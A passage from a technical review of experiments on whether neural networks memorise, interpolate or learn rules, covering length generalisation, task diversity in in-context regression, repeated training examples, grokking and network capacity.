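Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of different training tasks, from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two, for each of the 12 caps. They trained four networks at each of the 120 settings, 480 in total. They counted an error below 1 per cent of the largest possible value as success, and found three outcomes.

- With few tasks, networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. They had memorised the training tasks.
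- With many tasks from a small cap, networks succeeded on new tasks inside the cap but failed on the opposite side of the sphere.
- With many tasks from a large cap, networks succeeded in both places.

A random validation split would catch the first group but could not separate the second from the third. (The section on distinct examples discusses the threshold in the number of tasks.)

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial theory in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They analyse a transformer with one simplified attention layer, trained on tasks drawn from several flat subspaces. They prove that, with long enough prompts, the network can handle any weighted sum of training tasks, even in places where training tasks never occur. If the test tasks are tilted by an angle θ into directions absent from the training tasks, the error grows in proportion to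 sin²θ. They saw the same pattern in a larger, ordinary transformer.

This theory doesn't explain the transition at 120 degrees. Even a small cap contains ten tasks that point in independent directions, and every task on the sphere is a weighted sum of those ten, so the theory would predict success from any cap, given long enough prompts. It does suggest checking before training that the training tasks vary in every direction that the reserved tasks need. If the tenth weight were always zero in training, nothing would train the network to estimate it. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the term "hyperpolation" for predictions that require such a new dimension.

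### Distances between programs

Experimenters can also define distances between inputs or answers that aren't lists of numbers. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) does so for short arithmetic programs. In that study, a transformer received 1,000 pairs of numbers, x and f(x), and had to write a program that computes f, such as x + sin(x × x). The researchers listed every program with up to six operations, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. About seven million programs were left after they removed duplicates and programs with too few valid outputs.

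They measured the distance between two programs in two ways.

- For syntax, they broke each program's structure into small overlapping pieces and compared which pieces the programs contained.
- For behaviour, they ran both programs on the same inputs and compared the shapes of the resulting curves, ignoring their overall height and scale.

For each measure, they found the centre of all the programs and drew a boundary around it that enclosed 80 per cent of them. They trained networks on a million programs inside the boundary, then tested the networks on other programs inside it and on the outer 20 per cent. A program counted as correct if it gave the right output for all 1,000 inputs. The table shows the share of programs solved in a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

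| Distance measured by | Inner 80% | Outer 20% | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | −0.2% |
| Syntax | 18.8% | 13.0% | −30.5% |

The drop of over 30 per cent is relative and amounts to 5.8 percentage points. With ten attempts per problem, the network solved 41.6 per cent of the inner programs and 30.5 per cent of the outer ones. There was no drop when distance was measured by behaviour.

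One test reserves regions of behaviour, which is the network's input, and the other reserves regions of syntax, which is its output. The results therefore suggest that unfamiliar curves are no harder for the network as long as it can describe them with familiar kinds of programs.

The score of 13.0 per cent may overstate how often the network wrote an unfamiliar structure. Many programs compute the same function, and Voigt and colleagues accepted any program with the right outputs, so the network could solve an outer problem by writing an equivalent program from the inner region. But some of the drop may be because programs with unusual structures are harder to find. Training a comparison network on both regions would show how much of the drop this explains.

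A program just outside the boundary can have many close neighbours inside it, so distance from the centre is only a rough measure of novelty. In a separate experiment, Voigt and colleagues tested networks on programs sampled differently from their training programs and measured the distance from each test program to the nearest training program. The problems the networks solved were closer on average than those they failed. The researchers see this as a sign of interpolation, but the correlation could also arise if unusual programs are harder.

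Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. The gap between inner and outer syntax widened with more computation. Voigt and colleagues conclude that larger networks alone won't solve the problem and need to be combined with search. However, their largest network had only eight layers and trained for about a day on one graphics card, and none of the networks could write out intermediate reasoning. The trend may not hold with much more computation.

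### Inputs larger than any in training

Size defines a third kind of region. The experimenter trains on inputs up to a certain length, number of digits or number of points in a graph, and tests on larger ones. Checking whether an input belongs to the region is trivial, and no test input can have appeared in training.

Longer inputs can also make the correct answer ambiguous. Suppose one secret bit of the running example is the fifth in the string. If every training string has 40 bits, that bit is also the 36th from the end. Both descriptions fit the data, but they pick out different bits in a string of 50. The same happens with majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are ones. If every training string has 32 bits, the rule "more than 16 ones" fits the data equally well. Training on several lengths resolves both ambiguities.

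Even then, a network can fail on longer inputs for several reasons.

A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens, and one common design supplies it through a separate list of learned numbers for each position. Training never adjusts the lists for positions beyond the longest training input, so the network effectively receives random numbers there and can fail even if it has learned the right rule.

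A transformer may lack the depth to solve larger problems, because it has a fixed number of layers and each can do only a limited amount of work. The hand-built network for SimpleLogic, for example, could not solve problems that needed more steps than it had layers. A looped transformer avoids this limit by applying the same layers repeatedly. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains such networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers of up to 60.

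The network may have learned a rule that works only for the lengths in training, such as "more than 16 ones". *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarises a conjecture that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if the task can be solved by a simple enough program in RASP, a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer.

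*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that long training made language models worse on texts longer than those they had trained on. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55 per cent higher on a test of recall from long texts, but performance later fell by almost half. Dropout reduced the problem substantially. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) identified another cause, training steps that change the parameters too much at once. It tested models on sequences 64 times as long as the 2,048-token sequences they had trained on. Both papers studied ordinary text, so their results may not carry over to tasks with exact rules. If they do, the long training that grokking requires could improve accuracy on new inputs of familiar lengths while reducing it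 on longer ones.

Two further experiments can help separate these causes. The experimenter can place short training inputs at random positions within a longer frame, so training covers every position. If the network then succeeds on longer inputs, untrained positions were the problem. The experimenter can also train the same design directly on long inputs. If it learns them, it has enough layers, and the original failure must have another cause. If it doesn't, it lacks depth or training cannot find the solution.

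### How far networks generalise to longer inputs

The broadest recent comparison is *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, by Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026). They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, eight times the largest in training. For every task, they tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding positions, and trained each of the 27 combinations from five random starting points. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect answers scored 100 per cent. They counted a task as solved if any one network scored above 90 per cent at every size tested.

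Networks solved six of the 16 tasks graded in this way.

| Solved up to size 256 | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Whether all bits, or any bits, are ones | Parity of all bits |
| Majority | Binary addition |
| Whether all, or any, of a few fixed bits are ones | One kind of bracket, with limited nesting |
| Parity of a few fixed bits | Two kinds of brackets, with limited nesting |
| One kind of bracket, with unlimited nesting | Two kinds of brackets, with unlimited nesting |
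| Finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol | Chains of two such searches |
| | Chains of three such searches |
| | Whether a graph contains a given connection |
| | Whether a path exists in a directed graph |
| | Whether a path exists in an undirected graph |

The fourth solved task is sparse parity, the running example, so a transformer can learn it well enough to apply it to much longer strings. But success was often rare. For brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting, only one of the 27 combinations worked, and only from one of its five starting points. This shows that training can find a general solution, but not that it usually does. No position encoding worked for every task. The one success with brackets came from a network without position encoding, while the search for an earlier symbol worked with encodings based on the distance between tokens.

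Several of the failures had nothing to do with length. On the parity of all bits, networks got only 50 to 59 per cent of their training examples right, even on eight-bit strings. There are 256 such strings, so a network could easily have stored every answer, but the networks learned neither the rule nor a lookup table. On the question about a connection in a graph, networks failed when trained on final answers alone and succeeded when Altabaa and colleagues also gave them the answer for every connection. In both cases, a low score on long inputs would be misleading without the score on short ones.

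Networks trained only on final answers also failed in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), which used modular arithmetic tasks. The maximum training length ranged from 5 to 30 elements. On inputs twice that length, the networks never got more than 4 per cent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

Longer training examples may help more than additional short ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) derive guarantees that depend on both the number and length of examples, and find that increasing the length can be exponentially more efficient than increasing the number.

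Large language models can do better when they write out their reasoning. Altabaa and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, solved most of their task settings up to size 128 this way, with exceptions including binary addition. Without written reasoning, the five language models they tested reliably solved only two kinds of task at that size. But this is not a test on a reserved region, because outsiders do not know the lengths of the problems in GPT-5's training data.

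Splitting the work into pieces of familiar length can avoid much of the difficulty. In Sudoku experiments, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had a transformer reason in segments that were about as long in testing as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. According to the paper, this is much easier than handling longer inputs in one piece, where it remains difficult to go far beyond the training length reliably. As with the single-step system for SimpleLogic, success shows that the network can repeat a step many times, but each step is still of a size that appeared in training.

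## Varying the number of distinct examples

Besides reserving a region of inputs, the experimenter can vary how many distinct examples the training set contains. Plotting the network's score against this number often reveals how the network produces its answers.

1. Fix the network, the batch size and the number of training steps, so that every run uses the same total number of examples, counting repeats.
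2. Draw training sets of increasing size, each containing the smaller ones.
3. Train on each set, repeating its examples until they fill the fixed total.
4. Measure accuracy on training inputs, fresh inputs from the same generator and reserved inputs. Do this throughout training, because the results can reverse.
5. Repeat every run from several random starting points.

Each of the four strategies predicts a different set of curves as the number of distinct examples grows.

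| What the network does | Training inputs | Fresh inputs | Reserved inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Perfect until storage is full, then falling | Chance | Chance |
| Interpolation | Perfect or close to it | Rising gradually | Low, and sometimes falling |
| Shortcut | Flat at the shortcut's score | Flat at the same score | Flat at whatever the shortcut scores there |
| Rule | Perfect | Jumps from chance to perfect | Jumps at the same point |

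In the running example, a lookup table with room for 3.6 million bits would score 100 per cent on a million training answers, 84 per cent on ten million and 61 per cent on 100 million. Interpolation produces a different pattern. Suppose the experimenter reserves the strings with ones in two secret positions and one irrelevant position. The ten-position majority vote then gives roughly these results:

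| Distinct training strings | Fresh strings right | Reserved strings right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 12% |
| 1 million | 96% | Almost 0% |

More data makes the vote better on fresh strings and worse on reserved ones, which no network that had learned parity would do.

When the total number of training examples, counting repeats, is fixed, each distinct example appears less often as the number of distinct examples grows. The design therefore confounds the two, and a change in the curve may come from either. The experiments on repeated examples below show how much this matters.

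### Two reference predictors

In-context linear regression allows a more exact comparison, because the experimenter can calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would answer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M lists of eight weights at random and trained a transformer on prompts that used only those lists. Each prompt had up to 16 examples with new inputs and new noise, so no prompt recurred. The distinct items were the M tasks, each defined by one list of weights, and memorising meant storing those lists.

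The memorising predictor knows all M lists and assumes that one of them produced the prompt.

1. For each stored list w, it adds up the squared errors that w would make on the examples so far. Call the sum E(w).
2. It gives the list a weight of exp(−E(w)/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It averages the stored lists with these weights and applies the average to the new input.

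The generalising predictor assumes only that the weights came from a normal distribution, as the original M lists did. This leads to ridge regression, a standard formula that uses no stored tasks:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs in the prompt, y their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose each task has a single weight, the stored tasks have weights 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example in the prompt has the input 1 and the answer 2.2. After one example, the memorising predictor estimates the weight at 2.66 and ridge regression estimates it at 1.76. After ten, the memorising predictor's estimate has settled at 3.00, the stored weight nearer to 2.2, while the ridge regression estimate has reached 2.15 and is still approaching 2.2.

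Each predictor is optimal for its own distribution of tasks, so a network can minimise its training loss only by matching the memoriser. The two predictors become more alike as M grows, because a large enough set of stored tasks includes one close to any new task. A match with ridge regression is therefore evidence of generalisation only where the memoriser's predictions would still clearly differ.

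### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 tasks, the network of Raventós and colleagues closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from the memoriser and towards ridge regression. To find where the behaviour changed, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts per task. Up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to the memoriser. From about 33,000 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though this raised the training loss. The threshold was the same whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of steps.

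Lack of exposure cannot explain this, because in the basic run the network trained on 128 million prompts, or about 3,900 for each of 33,000 tasks. Lack of storage is not an obvious explanation either. A network of this design has about 1.6 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store the weights of every task to about 21 bits of precision, although it would also need some of its parameters to find the right task.

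Raventós and colleagues tested whether interpolation could explain the network's performance on new tasks. They replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. On these, it did no better than the memorising predictor when trained on 32 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when trained on 33,000.

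The threshold grew slowly as the problem became harder, from roughly 16,000 tasks in eight dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks to a fixed precision grows exponentially with dimension, so this slower growth is further evidence against blending.

Later work finds the same pattern in simpler models. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) held the number of prompts at 1.2 million and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen tasks narrowed both in a learner with fixed features and in one that learns its own. The fixed-feature learner improved on unseen tasks but got worse on seen ones, while the main change in the other learner was its improvement on unseen tasks.

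All these new tasks were fresh, not reserved, and a network trained on many tasks from a small spherical cap can still fail outside it. Training on more tasks can even make its performance there worse. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a simplified transformer whose training tasks varied strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The error fell steadily with the number of distinct tasks when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but when the test tasks lay in poorly matched directions, it could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. This is probably because, with more tasks, the network learns more accurately which directions it can usually ignore. A falling curve on reserved inputs therefore does not prove that a network is memorising or blending.

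### Generalisation that appears first and fades

With an intermediate number of tasks, whether a network memorises or generalises depends on when training stops. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on between one and 32,768 tasks and compared them with ridge regression and the memoriser throughout training. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards the memoriser, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. This is the reverse of grokking, in which generalisation comes late.

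Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same sequence in three settings: linear regression, a classification task, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They measured where a network stood between the two predictors with

relative distance = ½ (1 + (d_G − d_M)/d_GM),

where d_G and d_M are the distances from the network's predictions to those of the generaliser and the memoriser, and d_GM is the distance between the two predictors. The result is 0 for a perfect generaliser and 1 for a perfect memoriser.

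They explain the drift as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memoriser fits the training tasks better, but it needs a stored copy of every task, while the generaliser needs only a short formula. They describe the balance after t training steps as

log odds of memorising = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in training loss, ΔC measures how much more complex it is, and α and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary compression software and raising the compressed size to a power, which was a third fitted constant. Early in training t is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the memoriser's small advantage in loss adds up and eventually outweighs its extra complexity.

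Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

t* = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks raise ΔC, because there is more to store, and lower ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike. The exponent on ΔC/ΔL is above 1, so the duration of generalisation grows faster than the ratio. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would make generalisation last four times as long. With three fitted constants per setting, the formula matched the networks' predictions with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression. The researchers tested this fit only on sequences from the training tasks.

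The formula casts doubt on a fixed threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brought networks closer to ridge regression, even when they trained a smaller network for four times as long. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If they are right, some networks that appear to have generalised have not trained long enough to memorise. The trend in a network's distance from each predictor is therefore more informative than the final distance.

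### A race and a storage limit

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that two separate thresholds can account for these results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one.

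- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise the training chains and never learned a method that worked well on new ones.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, it learned the general method first and later switched to recognising chains.
- Above about 7,000, it should go on generalising however long it trains. This figure is an extrapolation, since nobody can train forever. A second method of estimating it gave about 5,000.

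The general method uses an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. The memorising network instead averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a single list of numbers, which identifies the chain, and then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied this list from a sequence of chain B into the network as it processed a sequence of chain A, the network predicted the next symbol from B's stored probabilities.

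The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head forms before the network memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some generalised early and others never did. The upper threshold appears to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

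A single network can use different strategies for different inputs. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that sequences from training tasks led small transformers to produce a blend of stored task representations, weighted roughly by how probable each task was. Sequences from new tasks produced activity in almost separate directions, which appeared only after training on enough different tasks. Evidence that a network has stored its training tasks therefore does not rule out that it can also work out new ones.

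### When repeated examples work better

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) held the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many were distinct. On three mathematical problems, they found that the best training sets repeated some examples.

The first problem was Charton's greatest common divisor task, scored by the stratified test. The second was to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Both were given to transformers with 35 million parameters. The next table shows averages over several runs, after about a billion training examples for the divisor task and 600 million for the multiplication task.

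| Distinct pairs | Divisors right, out of 100 | Accuracy on multiplication | Multiplication runs that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Almost every pair used once | 27 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

None of the four strategies predicts a curve that rises and then falls. Networks trained on fewer distinct examples overfitted. With a million distinct pairs, each shown about 1,000 times, the loss on new divisor problems began to rise while the training loss kept falling. The networks trained on the most varied data learned least. In multiplication, the networks that saw each example only once always output 0, the most common remainder, which is right 3 per cent of the time.

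The successful networks did not rely on memorisation, even though they saw examples repeatedly. The 25 million divisor pairs, each shown about 42 times, cover only one in 40,000 of the trillion possible pairs, so a lookup table would almost never contain a test pair. The network did have the capacity to memorise the answers. Small divisors are so common that each answer carries only about 2.4 bits, so 25 million answers need about half of what 35 million parameters can hold at 3.6 bits each. Showing each example only once ruled out memorising almost entirely, but it did not lead networks to learn the rule, since they can still learn a shortcut or give a constant answer.

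A network could score 100 per cent on multiplication without learning to multiply. The answer depends only on the two numbers' remainders after division by 67, and each of the 4,489 possible pairs of remainders occurs thousands of times among 25 million examples. The network could therefore work out the remainders and look up the answer in a small table. Testing it on pairs of remainders left out of training would show whether it had learned to multiply them.

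The third problem was to find the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along certain directions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent. In earlier work with single-use data, Charton had found that transformers with four layers could learn the task for five-by-five matrices, but that ten-by-ten matrices required eight layers. With 500 million training examples in total, counting repeats, four-layer networks learned the task for ten-by-ten matrices with 99 per cent accuracy in four of 30 runs on repeated data, while all five runs on single-use data failed. Three of the successful runs used 50 million distinct matrices and one used ten million.

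The eigenvalue result is weaker than the one for multiplication. If single-use runs also had a success rate of four in 30, five runs would all fail about half the time. The earlier failures make chance a less likely explanation, but a firm conclusion would need more single-use runs.

Charton and Kempe also found that a network can learn or overfit depending on its random starting point. They trained ten networks on the same 200,000 five-by-five matrices. In six of them, overfitting began before the network had learned the task, and accuracy stayed at about 2 per cent. The other four began to learn first and exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The average accuracy of the ten networks would therefore not represent any of them. As with the Markov chains, the outcome depended on whether learning or overfitting began first.

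### A small repeated set among new examples

To separate the effects of repetition and variety, Charton and Kempe then repeated a small, randomly chosen set of examples many times and filled the rest of training with new ones. In the divisor task, 50,000 repeated pairs made up a quarter of the 600 million training examples, so each appeared about 3,000 times. These networks got 67 divisors right on average, compared with 25 when almost all pairs were new. In the multiplication task, 15 of 26 runs with a repeated set of 2.5 million pairs reached 99 per cent accuracy, while none of the 30 runs that used each pair only once did.

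This result also removes the confound in the basic design. The networks with the small repeated set were trained on hundreds of millions of distinct pairs and still did well, so variety does not explain the weaker performance of the single-use networks.

Choosing easy or unusual pairs for the repeated set worked little or no better than choosing pairs at random. When each batch contained only repeated or only new examples, instead of a mix of both, the networks never got more than 15 divisors right and did not learn multiplication at all.

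### Why repetition can help

Two later studies reproduced the effect on simpler tasks and explained it as a way of getting training started. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the answer depends on only one of T tokens, each a list of d numbers. The network has to learn both which token to attend to and how to use it, and it gets almost no signal about either until it has partly learned the other. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

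Suppose the relevant token is the same fixed token in a share p of the examples. The network quickly learns what to do with that token, which teaches it where to look, and it can then learn from the other tokens too. In a simplified model, the length of the flat stretch is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With 64 numbers per token and p equal to a half, it is about a quarter as long as without repetition. The speed-up holds on test data without repeats, but it is temporary. Later learning is slower, and more realistic networks can overfit.

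*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on fewer distinct examples sped up learning on sparse parity, modular addition and in-context regression. In one sparse parity experiment, networks had to learn the parity of six secret bits in a 20-bit string. A network trained on 16,384 of the million or so possible strings learned the task in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all of them needed over 2,000. Each step used every example in the training set once, so training on the smaller set took about 99 per cent less computation, and the number of repeats cannot explain the difference in steps.

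Liu and colleagues attribute it to accidental correlations. In a random sample of n strings, features unrelated to the rule correlate slightly with the answers, by about 1/√n. These correlations make the output layer's weights grow early in training. The first layer, which has to find the secret bits, then learns faster because its learning signal is proportional to the size of those weights.

To test this, they trained the network first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with true ones. The network could learn nothing about parity from the random labels, but starting with them sped up training about as much as starting with a small set with true labels. Adjusting the size of each layer's initial weights, or giving each layer its own learning rate, reduced the advantage of small datasets and sometimes removed it.

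Poor results with single-use data may therefore reflect the training settings. Before concluding that a network cannot learn a rule from varied data, an experimenter should retune the learning rates and initial sizes for the largest dataset and train on it for longer. In Charton and Kempe's multiplication task, none of 30 runs with 100 million distinct pairs succeeded within 600 million training examples, but five of 19 succeeded within two billion. No runs with single-use data succeeded, even with two billion examples.

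The evidence from language models is mixed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) further trained models on worked solutions to reasoning problems and found that, for a fixed number of updates, repeating fewer solutions helped more reliably than adding new ones. This held even when the solutions ended in wrong answers. However, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeated documents can waste computation during a model's initial training on web text. Liu and colleagues do not expect their effect to be visible in most ordinary text, which already contains many near-copies and lacks the clear structure of a parity or a sum.

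## Varying the size of the network and of the problem

A network can fail on new inputs because it is too small, because it had too few examples, or because training could not find the rule. An experimenter can separate these causes by testing every combination of several network sizes and several problem sizes.

### Running the grid

1. Pick one measure of problem size, such as the length of the string, the number of secret bits or the number of training examples, and hold the others fixed.
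2. Pick several sizes of one network design, usually by changing its width. For each cell of the grid, divide the dataset complexity K by the network's capacity, measured on random data. This ratio, f, should run from far below 1 to well above it.
3. Train several networks per cell from different random starting points, and retune the learning rate for each size.
4. Record when each network first gets 99 per cent of its training examples right, and when it first does so on fresh inputs.
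5. Mark runs that miss a threshold within the time limit as unresolved. Dropping them from the averages makes slow settings look faster than they are.
6. Repeat the most informative cells with a reserved region.

The input format should stay the same across the grid. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) does this by drawing whole numbers from the same range for every training-set size, so the inputs don't get longer as the training set grows.

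The four strategies leave different patterns in the grid.

| What the network does | Smallest network that fits the training set | Fresh inputs, as the input space grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Grows in proportion to K | Chance, apart from repeats |
| Interpolation | Grows with the number of stored examples | Falls as similar examples become rarer or less informative |
| Shortcut | Small, but the fit is only as good as the shortcut | Unchanged while the shortcut holds |
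| Rule | Grows only with the complexity of the rule | Perfect until training no longer finds the rule |

In the running example, lengthening the string from 40 to 100 bits multiplies the number of possible inputs by 2^60. But specifying the three secret positions takes only 17.3 bits instead of 13.3, so a network that has learned the rule needs little beyond the extra input connections to handle the longer string.

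### When the data outgrow the network

Morris and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of web text. As the training set grew past a network's capacity, the network stored less and less detail about individual sequences.

They measured this partly by giving networks the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checking whether the networks completed it exactly. Networks trained on very small sets completed every sequence. As the training set grew, the share of sequences completed fell, then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the share of unseen sequences the networks could complete. The remaining successes therefore came from predictable text rather than stored examples.

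They also used a network's loss on a sequence to guess whether that sequence had been in the training set. For a network with 1.56 billion parameters, the guesses scored 96 out of 100 when the network had been trained on 18.9 million examples and 55 when it had been trained on 170.7 million. Random guessing would score 50.

The test loss showed double descent. It rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the network's capacity, then dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can't store every example separately has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

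However, test loss can fall even when a network has found no pattern. Morris and colleagues also report double descent on random bit strings, which contain no patterns, so the drop there can only mean that the network makes fewer confident mistakes. They describe the change at full capacity as the start of "grokking", but grokking in the usual sense comes from longer training on a fixed dataset and happens in networks far below capacity.

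### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*, using small arithmetic tables. Division modulo 97 has 9,312 possible questions, and they trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of them. They represented each number as a separate symbol, which gave the network no information about its size.

The network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the half of the questions not used in training barely changed until about step 100,000, and approached 100 per cent only near step one million. An experimenter who had stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

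The network had enough room to memorise the training answers, so lack of space did not force it to generalise. The answers amount to about 31,000 bits, and the network had some 400,000 parameters outside its embedding table. Those parameters could hold the answers ten times over at 0.785 bits per parameter, and 47 times over at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Power and colleagues trained networks on a task about combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training data covered 25 to 30 per cent of the table of combinations, near the smallest share that worked, each 1 per cent reduction in data added 40 to 50 per cent to the time needed to generalise. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training.

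On some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Such formulas are harder for these networks, but the networks might still have learned them with more training. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, and the network in the division experiment had hardly begun to generalise by then.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) mapped the settings in which grokking occurs on a task similar to the running example. They trained over a thousand networks, nine for each combination of settings, to find the parity of the first three bits in a 30-bit string from 1,200 examples. With too little weight decay, networks only memorised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later, and with more still, they generalised straight away. With too much, they learned nothing. In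 some settings, a network generalised, went back to memorising and then generalised again.

### The time to memorise and the time to generalise

If a network has room to memorise and can also learn the rule, which it does first may depend on which is faster. Song and Ye tested this on modular division by measuring two durations for each network size.

- The memorising time is the number of epochs a network takes to fit 99 per cent of a set of random answers, with as many examples as the arithmetic training set.
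- The generalising time is the number of epochs it takes to get 99 per cent of unseen division questions right.

They did this for ten primes from 97 to 139, always training on half the table. They used ten random starting points for each network size and stopped training after 5,000 epochs. They found three regimes as the networks grew.

- The smallest networks did badly on both training and test questions.
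- Medium-sized networks became accurate on both at about the same time, with no delay.
- Larger networks fitted the training questions first and generalised later.

For the prime 107, a medium-sized network with about 137,000 parameters could have stored its training answers 2.8 times over, by Song and Ye's capacity estimate. At least one of its ten runs still generalised without delay. With about 145,000 parameters, all ten runs had a delay, although the shortest delay was only one epoch.

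The memorising times show why spare room was not enough. For all primes and network sizes, they followed roughly one curve,

epochs = 12.07 exp(11.11 f),

where f is dataset complexity divided by capacity. A network that needs a tenth of its capacity (f = 0.1) takes about 37 epochs to memorise the answers. One that needs half (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100. Each increase of 0.06 in f doubles the time. The measurements covered values of f from 0.018 to 0.513, and the curve reaches the limit of 5,000 epochs at about 0.54. If it continued to f = 1, a network would need some 800,000 epochs to fill its whole capacity, so a network with just enough room would almost certainly find the rule first.

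The curve also fits the original grokking experiment reasonably well. In that experiment f was about 0.1, for which the curve gives 36 epochs, or roughly 350 steps. Power and colleagues' network fitted its training set in under 1,000 steps.

Song and Ye then compared the size at which the two times cross with the size at which all ten runs first showed a delay. The two sizes rose together across the ten primes, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The delays typically began in networks about 32 per cent smaller than the crossing predicted.

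At 145,000 parameters and the prime 107, Song and Ye's fitted curves give about 180 epochs for generalising and more than 500 for memorising, so the network could not have fitted its training questions first by memorisation alone. The short delay probably means that a partly learned rule helped it with the training questions, and that memorising a few of the rest put training accuracy slightly ahead.

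Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with dropout off, which makes the training score look worse. With dropout off, networks memorised random answers two to 14 times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some small networks that appeared to generalise at once may therefore have fitted their training answers slightly before they generalised.

### A predicted limit near the prime 168

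Song and Ye also predicted that for large enough primes, no network of any size would grok consistently. They fitted one curve to each time:

generalising time = A p^(−0.45) P^(−1.11),

memorising time = 2.94 exp(15.5 f),

where p is the prime, P is the number of parameters and A is a constant of about 800 million. In a very large network, f is close to zero and the memorising time can't fall below about three epochs, while the generalising time keeps falling. Memorising is therefore faster only in a middle range of sizes. A larger prime means more answers to memorise, so this range shrinks, and the curves stop crossing at p = 167.89. The uncertainty interval runs from 149 to 193.

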